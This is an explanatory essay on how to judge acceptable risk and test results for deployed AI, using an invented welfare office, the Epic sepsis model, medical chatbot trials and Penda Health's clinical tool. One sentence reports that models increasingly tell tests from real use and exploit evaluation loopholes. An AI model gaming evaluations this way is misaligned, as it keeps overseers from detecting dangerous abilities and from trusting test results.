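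A third test is whether the new system is no worse than the process it replaces. The car industry calls this positive risk balance. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) regard the test as necessary but hard to apply fairly. A new robotaxi on quiet streets in good weather should not get credit for beating an average driver in a 12-year-old car in the snow. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. Deaths are also rare, at about one per 74 million miles in the United States, so a fleet must drive a very long way before anyone can compare the rates. In a more recent essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*,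 Koopman says that no company has enough data yet.

Koopman and Widen also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. A car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car even if its self-driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. The same could happen at the welfare office if it began texting claimants about deadlines on the day it installed the model. Wrongful refusals might fall because of the texts even though the model was adding to them.

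The fourth test concerns marginal risk, the difference between a system's risk and that of a chosen baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to misuse. For a deployer, the most useful baseline is the best alternative available now, which may be better than the old process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature industries mostly use a different method, comparing the risk left after safeguards with criteria fixed in advance. It warns that AI developers use the newer concept of marginal risk inconsistently. One danger is that the baseline moves. If each developer compares its model with the riskiest one already on sale, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

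### Why fewer deaths on average may not be enough

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that the public would probably not accept it, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

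This is mainly a prediction about public opinion, and the public can be wrong. A better reason to object is that such a clear pattern, which Koopman calls a risk hot spot, suggests a fixable fault. If so, keeping the cars out of school zones until the manufacturer had fixed it would prevent nearly all the deaths, so the choice is not just between 10,000 deaths and 40,000.

The other reason is that the people who benefit may not be the people put at risk. In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxis never kill their affluent passengers, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500, the figure for 2022, to about 22,500, yet total deaths would still be far below 40,000. A pedestrian who can't afford the taxis could reasonably complain that her walk to work had become three times as dangerous for the benefit of people who can.

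Koopman treats acceptable safety as a set of constraints that a vehicle must meet. It must be at least as safe on average as comparable human-driven vehicles, must not substantively increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users, and must drive defensively and follow the road rules unless it has a good reason not to. A very good result on one constraint can't make up for failing another. Koopman and Widen add that the law already works this way for individuals, since "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles also recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before.

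Koopman accepts that meeting the constraints may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. If nobody could fix or contain the fault in his school-zone example, keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, which is not obviously right. The argument for constraints is strongest when there is a less harmful way to get most of the benefit.

### The four tests at the welfare office

Suppose that before the invented office bought its model, it wrongly refused 1,000 eligible claimants a year, and every claimant faced the same 1% risk. With the model, wrongful refusals fall to 800 a year. But 10,000 of the claimants, like the cleaner, have irregular earnings, and the model handles their records badly.

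| Claimants | Wrongful refusals before | Wrongful refusals after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with irregular earnings | 100 | 600 | 1% | 6% |
| 90,000 others | 900 | 200 | 1% | About 0.2% |
| All 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1% | 0.8% |

The office could also use the model for the 90,000 and keep the old procedure for the 10,000. If the two groups' results don't depend on each other, that would leave 200 + 100 = 300 wrongful refusals, and nobody would be worse off than before. Suppose this arrangement would cost an extra £300,000 a year in staff time.

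Whether the deployment passes depends on the limit and on whose risk the office compares with it. Under an absolute limit of 2%, it passes if the office looks at the average claimant, whose risk is 0.8%, but fails if the office looks at the people most exposed, as the HPA does. Under a limit of 10%, it passes either way, even though the cleaner's risk has grown sixfold.

ALARP would require the office to keep the old procedure for irregular earners. Doing so prevents 500 wrongful refusals for £300,000, or £600 each. If the benefit is worth £400 a month, a wrongly refused claimant loses £800 in two months, before counting any rent arrears or distress. The precaution therefore costs less than the harm it prevents, and ALARP would excuse the office from taking it only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to that harm. This reasoning doesn't use the old refusal rate, so the deployment would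 still fail the test if the model had made every claimant a little safer, as long as such a cheap improvement was available.

The model wrongly refuses fewer people in total than the process it replaced, but many more irregular earners. Fewer wrongful refusals may not mean less harm, because some may do more harm than others. Irregular earners may well have smaller savings to fall back on. Suppose a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm to an irregular earner as to anyone else. The total harm was 900 + 100w before the model and is 200 + 600w with it, so the model increases total harm if w is greater than 1.4. A fairly small difference in savings would be enough for that.

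Requiring that no group be worse off is hard in practice, because anyone who divides the claimants finely enough will find some group whose refusals went up. In a group of 100 people with a 1% risk of refusal, a rise from one refusal to three could easily be chance, but a rise from 100 to 600 among 10,000 people could not. The office should name the groups that concern it before it looks at the results, and ask claimants which ones it has missed.

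The marginal risk depends on the baseline. The deployment causes 200 fewer wrongful refusals than the old procedure, but 500 more than using the model only for the 90,000. If a neighbouring office runs software that wrongly refuses 1,200 people, a vendor could claim that the deployment prevents 400 wrongful refusals. The comparison with the split arrangement should decide the matter because the office can choose that arrangement, and by that comparison the deployment is not acceptable.

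The case would be harder if the office had to use one procedure for everyone. It would then have to weigh 700 fewer wrongful refusals among most claimants against 500 more in a group that was previously no worse off than the rest. None of the four tests can settle that without a judgement about fairness.

### Who may accept a risk for someone else

HSE describes one aim of regulation as reducing a risk to one that people are "prepared to live with" for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. That makes sense for someone who can refuse the risk. But applying for her benefit doesn't mean that the cleaner has accepted the risk, because she needs the money to pay the rent, only one office can grant it, and she probably doesn't know that a model scores her claim.

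So somebody else decides for her. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a "risk owner" judges whether further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. At the welfare office, the risk owner would probably be a manager, who saves £300,000 by leaving irregular earners in the model and will never go without a payment herself. The manager may be honest, but she shouldn't make this decision alone.

Britain handled nuclear power more openly. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish its thinking on risk. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the resulting 1988 paper gave guidance on tolerable levels of risk by comparing them with other risks that society accepts in return for benefits. Some of the numerical targets that ONR inspectors use come from arguments made at public inquiries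 and from government policy statements. A published number is much easier to dispute than a manager's private opinion that a risk is acceptable.

A ministry could do the same for welfare offices by hearing claimants, publishing the highest risk that any group may face, and requiring each office to report its results by group. A hearing would not give claimants the power to block a system, just as Amsterdam's Participation Council could not block Smart Check.

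van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, meet the same problem with autonomous robots. They call it the challenge of authority selection: who may choose the values when not everyone can take part? An elected legislature has a better claim than an office manager, but it can still sacrifice a minority. At the welfare office 90% of claimants gain from the model, and a majority of them might happily vote for it. A limit on the risk to each group protects the cleaner only if the majority can't waive it whenever that is convenient. van Lier and colleagues also require the assessment of the remaining risk to stay open to revision, so a ministry that accepted the model on the strength of its average should look again once it sees the 6%.

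Consent would help if claimants could really refuse. The office could let anyone choose the old procedure, without delay and without treating the choice as suspicious. But people have to know they are at risk before they can use this option. If one in ten irregular earners opted out, the office would still wrongly refuse about 550 irregular earners. Making the old procedure their default would work much better.

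Appeals can shorten a loss, but only for people who appeal. If half of the 600 appeal and win, 300 irregular earners still never get their money, which is three times the total number of people the office wrongly refused before it had the model. If the office keeps paying until the tribunal decides, most of the risk moves from claimants to public funds, because some ineligible people will be paid for longer.

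Compensation also changes the office's incentives. If the office had to pay £1,000 for each wrongful refusal, on top of the missing benefit, the extra 500 refusals would add £500,000 to its costs, and keeping the old procedure for irregular earners would be cheaper. But payment is a poor substitute for some losses. Koopman and Widen think that reducing risk to probability and severity works best where money is a morally acceptable remedy. Back payment with interest may be adequate for a claimant who borrowed from her sister for a fortnight, but it does much less for one who has been evicted and whose children have had to change schools.

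## What test results show about safety in real use

Whatever standard of acceptable risk the welfare office applies, it needs to know how many eligible claimants it will refuse. Before deployment it can only estimate this number, usually from a test that someone else ran on other people's claims. The estimate is unreliable if the test conditions differed from the office's in a way that affects refusals.

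### Intended purpose, operational design domain and external validity

A system's intended purpose is the use, users and conditions its provider says it is meant for. The company that sells the welfare model might say it is meant to help trained officers choose which claims to check. If the office let the model stop payments without an officer, it would be using the model for a different purpose, and the company's test results would be a poor guide to the effects.

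The operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers have built a system to handle. For a self-driving car, it might be dry motorways in daylight. For the welfare model, it might be claims with wage records less than two weeks old. The cleaner's late wage record would put her claim outside the domain. An office that knows about this limit can check the date of each wage record and send claims with older records to an officer without scoring them. It can't do this if the company never worked out the limit or didn't disclose it.

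External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for people, places and times that the study didn't cover. Two offices can both use the model within its design domain and still get very different results.

Results in real use often differ from test results because the cases are different. Suppose a model flags 60% of ineligible claims and 3.3% of eligible ones. The company tests it on 1,000 claims of each kind, and it flags 600 ineligible claims and 33 eligible ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. But in the office that uses the model, only 3% of the 100,000 claims are ineligible. At the same rates, the model flags 1,800 of the 3,000 ineligible claims and about 3,200 of the 97,000 eligible ones, so only 36% of its flags are correct.

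The users or the workflow may differ too. HMRC changed both between its Child Benefit pilot and the rollout.

Finally, the test may use a poor measure of the outcome people care about. The company may have counted a flag as correct whenever an officer went on to stop the payment, so wrongly suspending the cleaner's benefit would count as a success.

General-purpose models can behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. The welfare office's scoring model can't behave differently in a test, because it gives the same claim the same score wherever it runs.

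### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

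Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert for 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised none for 83% of the patients without it (its specificity). About 7% of patients had sepsis. For 1,000 patients, those figures work out like this:

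| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 alerts, 23 were correct, or about 13%. The published figure is 12% because it uses the exact share of patients with sepsis, 6.6%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and two thirds of sepsis cases would have triggered no alert.

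Even if sensitivity and specificity were exactly the same at another hospital, the share of correct alerts could differ from 12%, because it depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. In a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, about a third of alerts would be correct.

The percentage of correct alerts also doesn't show how much the model helped, since doctors may already have suspected sepsis in the patients it flagged. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients made up 7% of all those with sepsis, and were the ones an alert could have helped most.

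These results came from one health system, and Epic has since replaced the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the new version on its own patients before using it. Local training is a sensible response to differences between hospitals' patients, but it can't show whether a nurse who gets eight alerts will still look carefully at the eighth.

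### Members of the public and medical chatbots

Wong and colleagues compared alerts with patients' records, so their study did not involve users. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how people interact with a model in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. Their experiment tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home.

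Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

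When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

The models alone were much worse at choosing a course of action than at recognising illnesses, and chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Testing only whether the models could recognise an illness would not have shown how often they gave the wrong advice about what to do.

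The conversations reveal where the information went missing.

| Model | Model alone named a relevant condition | A relevant condition came up in the conversation | Participant's answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the participants' conversations with the model and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

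Further errors arose in the models' replies and in how participants used them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

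Scores on a standard benchmark did not predict this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among participants. An exam question provides the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, so it doesn't test the steps that went wrong, which were getting the facts from a worried person and persuading that person to act on the answer.

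Testers could try to add those steps cheaply by having a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Simulated patients probably describe their symptoms in a way that suits another model, which real patients have no reason to do.

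The participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25, though, and weren't ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. Bean and colleagues also collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, which would help with missing symptoms, so 34.5% is not an estimate for the chatbots people use now. Researchers need to repeat the experiment with real people to find out whether newer chatbots do better, because the older models already had good exam scores and a higher score wouldn't be enough to show it.

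### Three studies of one tool at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read an officer's notes and point out possible mistakes. Researchers have studied it in three different ways.

#### The audit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 audit in which Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of the tool. The team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and found no unsafe responses. It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't assess one case because the notes had too little detail.

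An audit of this size can detect common problems but not uncommon ones. If 3% of all responses had been harmful, a random sample of 99 would have contained none about one time in 20, since 0.97⁹⁹ is about 0.05. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, with one response per visit, 3% would mean 12,000 harmful responses a year.

The audit did find that officers often ignored correct advice. They also had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background, using GPT-4o. A green tick now means no concerns, a yellow bell means optional advice, and a red alert pops up and stays until the officer acknowledges it.

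#### The comparison of 39,849 visits

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half its clinicians, chosen at random. For the others it ran the tool in shadow mode, recording the alerts without displaying them. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that many were getting the tool's advice too late to use it. The tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which hadn't happened in tests before the launch. Even correct advice may be useless if it arrives after the clinician has told the patient what to do, because the clinician may be embarrassed to take it back. Engineers reworked the software until responses took less than three seconds on average.

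Many red alerts also had no effect. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response on some part of the visit was still a red alert. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little better than those who couldn't. Penda checked the alerts and found them generally good. It then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers', and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

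Some clinicians may not have seen these alerts, and others may have had good reasons to disagree with them. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them, because the tool didn't yet display red alerts reliably.

The benefits grew after the first month. Korom and colleagues found 6% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool in that month, which could have been chance, and 16% fewer in the main period. Treatment errors were 4% and 13% lower in the same two periods. The underlying model, GPT-4o, did not change. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, although Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions.

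The 16% reduction meant one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits, which is a lot for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. One reason to be careful with the figure is that OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits how far OpenAI's interest could have affected their ratings. Another reason is that the doctors agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error.

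They also saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never wrote down the answers would seem to improve as soon as the tool reminded her to record them. When the researchers called patients, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

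#### The randomised trial

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to test whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

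The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients, and doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged the reported problems. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

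These raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, where anything below 1 favours the tool. One reason for the change may be that the two groups had a different mix of clinics. A single clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of the patients with the tool and only 9% of those without it, so if its patients were harder to treat, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one or a slight harm.

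As in the earlier comparison, the notes improved when officers had the tool, with reviewers rating diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation more highly. A panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate, 31 somewhat and 11 clearly. Because these were all red alerts and came from a newer version, the rate can't be compared directly with the audit of 100 responses, but it shows the kind of problem a small audit can miss.

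Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe, but it would be more accurate to say that they found no sign of harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. The researchers themselves warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference doesn't establish equal safety.

### Why rare harms need very large trials

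The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few changes to primary care could achieve that. One investigator explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better decisions may change outcomes only slightly.

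A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm to detect a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a tenth of all treatment failures, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

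per arm. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so looking for an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients.

That figure is based on the assumption that patients' results are independent. In the Penda trial, each officer saw about 90 patients, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results because some officers are better than others. To allow for this clustering, the trial's planners multiplied their sample size by 1.5. Doing the same here gives about 110,000 patients per arm, or 220,000 in total. Penda enrolled 9,691 in 12 weeks. At that pace, the larger trial would take more than five years, and OpenAI would have replaced the model several times before the trial ended.

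Rare harms are hard to detect even when the effect is large. Before allowing for clustering, a trial needs about 1,140 patients per arm to detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 2% to 4%. If the harm affects one patient in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 per arm to detect a doubling.

The welfare office has the same difficulty with evictions. Suppose two of the 5,000 claimants it flags would lose their homes in an ordinary year. If four lose them in the model's first year, the increase could easily be chance. The office would do better to measure something that happens more often and leads to evictions, such as the number of days eligible claimants go without money. It then needs a reason to believe that fewer such days will mean fewer evictions.

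### When better notes may not mean better care

Medical researchers often measure the quality of notes for the same reason. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tested whether better notes are a good sign of better care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which. Because of a software error, this blinding worked properly only for the last 491 patients.

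The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the tool, and reported in 95% of cases that it had helped them provide better care. The doctors who had examined the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could have been due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often but included more tests that were useless.

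Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes on 59 patients to doctors from a teaching hospital who had never met the patients. These reviewers thought the advice had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The clinic's doctors put the reduction for the same patients at four points, again too small to distinguish from chance.

Someone who reads only the notes can't see a symptom that the health worker overlooked, so a plan can fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient. But the reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The more highly trained reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors at the clinic may have known which patients wouldn't keep taking the tablets.

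Laboratory tests don't depend on either group's opinion. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, and compared the results with the tests the health workers had wanted to order. With the model's advice, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They were no better with it at testing the patients who turned out to be ill.

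These results give some reason to doubt Penda's 16%, which also came from doctors who read notes, but they don't refute it. Penda used a different tool and spent weeks coaching its staff, whereas each health worker in Kano saw only 25 to 40 patients during the study. The Kano workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, though coaching might have improved their choices.

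### Designing a test around the place of use

Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before any public deployment, starting with invented scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only if the results are good. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes deciding what to measure by starting with the worries of people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions. Evaluators then turn each worry into something they can observe, and decide whether testing the model alone is enough or whether they need to watch people at work.

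One example is a rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates more work later. They couldn't tell from an accuracy score, which would also leave out some of the tool's influence on hiring. A recruiter in a hurry may read only the applications at the top of the list, so the order could determine who gets an interview even if nobody considers the scores.

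*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage process that begins with finding out what matters in a particular setting. Evaluators then design the tests, run them, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and keep checking as conditions change. Evaluators at different sites would use the same definitions, so one school's findings about a classroom chatbot could be compared with another's.

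Both proposals address better questions than most benchmarks do, but their examples are only illustrations. Neither proposal tests whether an evaluation planned this way predicts harm more accurately than a simpler one. The process is also expensive, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations couldn't sustain it alone. They recommend shared methods and support.

The welfare office could do a more modest test by borrowing Penda's use of shadow mode. It would run the model on every claim but show the flags to only half of its officers, chosen at random. It would then thoroughly investigate all the flagged claims, including those whose flags no officer saw, and count how many eligible people each group had suspended. This would test the model together with the office's own claimants, staff and procedures.

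Suppose officers wrongly suspend 4% of flagged claimants when they can't see the model's flags and 7% when they can. By the formula above, the office would need about 900 flagged claims in each group, or 1,350 after allowing for clustering. At 5,000 flags a year, it would have enough claims for both groups in six to seven months. It still couldn't learn much about evictions in that time, so it would have to keep recording them after the trial.

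## When human review makes a system safer

In the imagined welfare office trial, officers who could see the model's flags wrongly suspended more people than officers who couldn't. If real officers behaved like that, leaving the final decision to a person would do little to protect claimants from the model's mistakes.

Many policymakers turn first to a safeguard often called a human in the loop, a person who makes or approves the final decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this safeguard as quickly becoming the default in American policy on government AI, and the EU AI Act has an article on human oversight.

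Human review corrects a system's mistake only if the reviewer notices it, knows better than the system in that case, has time to check, and is allowed to overrule the system. If each condition held for 80% of the system's mistakes, independently of the others, the reviewer would correct about 41% of them.

### Noticing a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead an officer to suspend the cleaner's benefit because the screen shows a flag, or to approve a claim with an obvious error because the model didn't flag it.

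The health workers in Kano nearly always said that the language model's comments had helped, but the doctors who examined the same patients found errors in almost as many revised plans as original ones. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than an experiment with deliberately wrong advice would be. The workers rejected most of the suggestions, so they weren't simply obeying, and some may have checked the suggestions carefully but lacked the knowledge to judge them.

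Noticing is harder still when the reviewer has nothing to do most of the time. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore keeps the hardest part of the job and spends the time between emergencies monitoring the machine, which people do badly.

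The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on how well people monitor automated systems in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found lapses of attention in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are also worse at detecting failures when the machine rarely fails, so human monitoring can get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

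### Knowing better than the system

A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can do little except agree with its output or guess. The staff in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot could do more because they had payroll records, which the travel matching hadn't used. A welfare officer who rings the cleaner's employer also gets information beyond the model's inputs.

The reviewer's skill matters too, and working with the system may weaken it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

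Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four Polish centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, then randomly assigned examinations to take place with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI before and after the change. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

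The main comparison is between earlier and later patients, so the random assignment doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. The mix of patients matters a lot, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over. An analysis that adjusted for age and sex still found lower odds after the change (odds ratio 0.69). Other differences between the two groups of patients, or other changes at the clinics, could still explain part of the fall.

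It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, which seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to find an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the tool to flag adenomas and looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case. Scimex notes that the result may not apply to less experienced doctors. They could be affected more, since someone who trains with the tool may never learn to manage without it.

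Loss of skill may also have contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Elish (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019) writes that two of the three pilots had far less varied flying experience than the third and had flown mainly highly automated Airbuses. Some accounts blame deskilling for their failure to recover from a stall. Elish adds that automation has made flying significantly safer overall. Skill loss is therefore a poor reason to give up a useful tool, but whoever deploys one should test the person's unaided skill before counting on it as the backup.

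### Time and permission to overrule

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the university's Ford School (2025). At the welfare office, the officers' schedule could matter as much as the model. Suppose 1,600 of the model's 5,000 flags are mistaken, and the office refuses every flagged claim an officer doesn't clear. All the figures in this table are invented.

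| | 5 minutes a case | 30 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per year | About 417 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Mistaken flags cleared | 800 (50%) | 1,440 (90%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 800 | 160 |

The longer review takes about 2,083 extra hours and prevents 640 wrongful refusals, or roughly three and a quarter hours for each. If an officer's time costs £25 an hour, the office spends about £80 to prevent a claimant from wrongly losing £400 a month. The office would struggle to justify the five-minute review under the British test of reasonable practicability.

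Extra time helps only if an officer can use it to learn something. Five minutes is enough to reread the file, and thirty may be enough to call an employer. If the employer doesn't answer, the officer may know no more after thirty minutes than after five.

The share of mistaken flags that officers clear can also be misleading. Officers who tossed a coin would clear 800 of the 1,600 mistaken flags, the same number as the officers with five minutes, but they would also clear 1,700 of the 3,400 correct ones.

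The 90% might not last, either. Suppose the office buys a better model that makes only 400 mistaken flags. If officers get so used to the model being right that they clear only 20% of those flags, 320 people will wrongly lose their benefit, twice as many as with the worse model.

An officer who is allowed to overrule the model may still have good reasons not to. At five minutes a case, the target for a seven-hour day is 84 cases. If upholding a flag takes one click but clearing it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, an officer who wants to meet that target will uphold doubtful flags.

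Overruling a machine can also make things worse when the operators lack the information to do it well. At Three Mile Island, the operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, because they thought too much water was flowing. Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and that the operators wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full.

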